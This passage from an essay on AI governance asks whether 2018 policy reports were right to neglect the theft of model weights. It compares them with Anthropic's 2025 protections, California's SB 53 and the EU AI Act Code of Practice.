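Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It designed them to keep out criminals, most corporate spies and many other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. The Malicious Use report makes much the same distinction on page 59, but Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from it and tried to stop the other attackers even though it couldn't promise to stop the strongest.

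California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying by outsiders or their own staff. The law sets no minimum level of security, but developers must provide the protection they describe.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Under its Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, each developer is to specify which thieves, including insiders, its defences should stop. The Code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one.

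That exemption rests on the same reasoning as the "little worth stealing" explanation. In 2018 it would have covered many research models, since their developers often published the weights or someone else soon released something better. The large private classifiers on page 42 of the Malicious Use report would not have qualified if they really were better than anything public.

### Was the low priority right at the time?

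There is a good case that giving model theft so little attention was reasonable at the time. The Malicious Use report covered many urgent problems in 100 pages, including automated fraud, armed drones and fake videos, and some of these were already hurting people. A detailed standard for protecting weights would have been based on the image classifiers and game-playing programs of the day. Most of it would have needed rewriting by the time anyone had a model that a foreign government would risk its spies to steal.

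Ordinary cybersecurity also covers much of the problem. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were targeted fake emails and malicious software, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". An intruder trying to steal a model's weights would probably start with a fake email too. Any security consultant in 2018 would have advised a laboratory to train its staff to spot these emails, and that training would have protected its models even if nobody there had considered model theft. And if the governance reports had urged laboratories to keep their models secret, academics might have lost access to them years before any serious danger justified it.

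These arguments are convincing about spending and detailed recommendations, but less so about research questions, which take almost no effort to ask. Brundage and colleagues filled more than 20 pages of Appendix B with questions, some on subjects as remote from daily practice as whether to monitor the world's computing hardware. A question about how a laboratory could stop someone from copying its models would have fitted in easily.

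Some defences also take years to prepare. Engineers have to design security features into a chip long before anyone can buy it, and Open Philanthropy spent 16 months looking for one security expert without success. Raising the question early might have led a few people to start this work before it was urgent. The omission is hardest to defend in Dafoe's agenda, which was about AI that would by definition be worth stealing. Even if no model in 2018 was worth stealing, Dafoe could have asked what would happen when one was.
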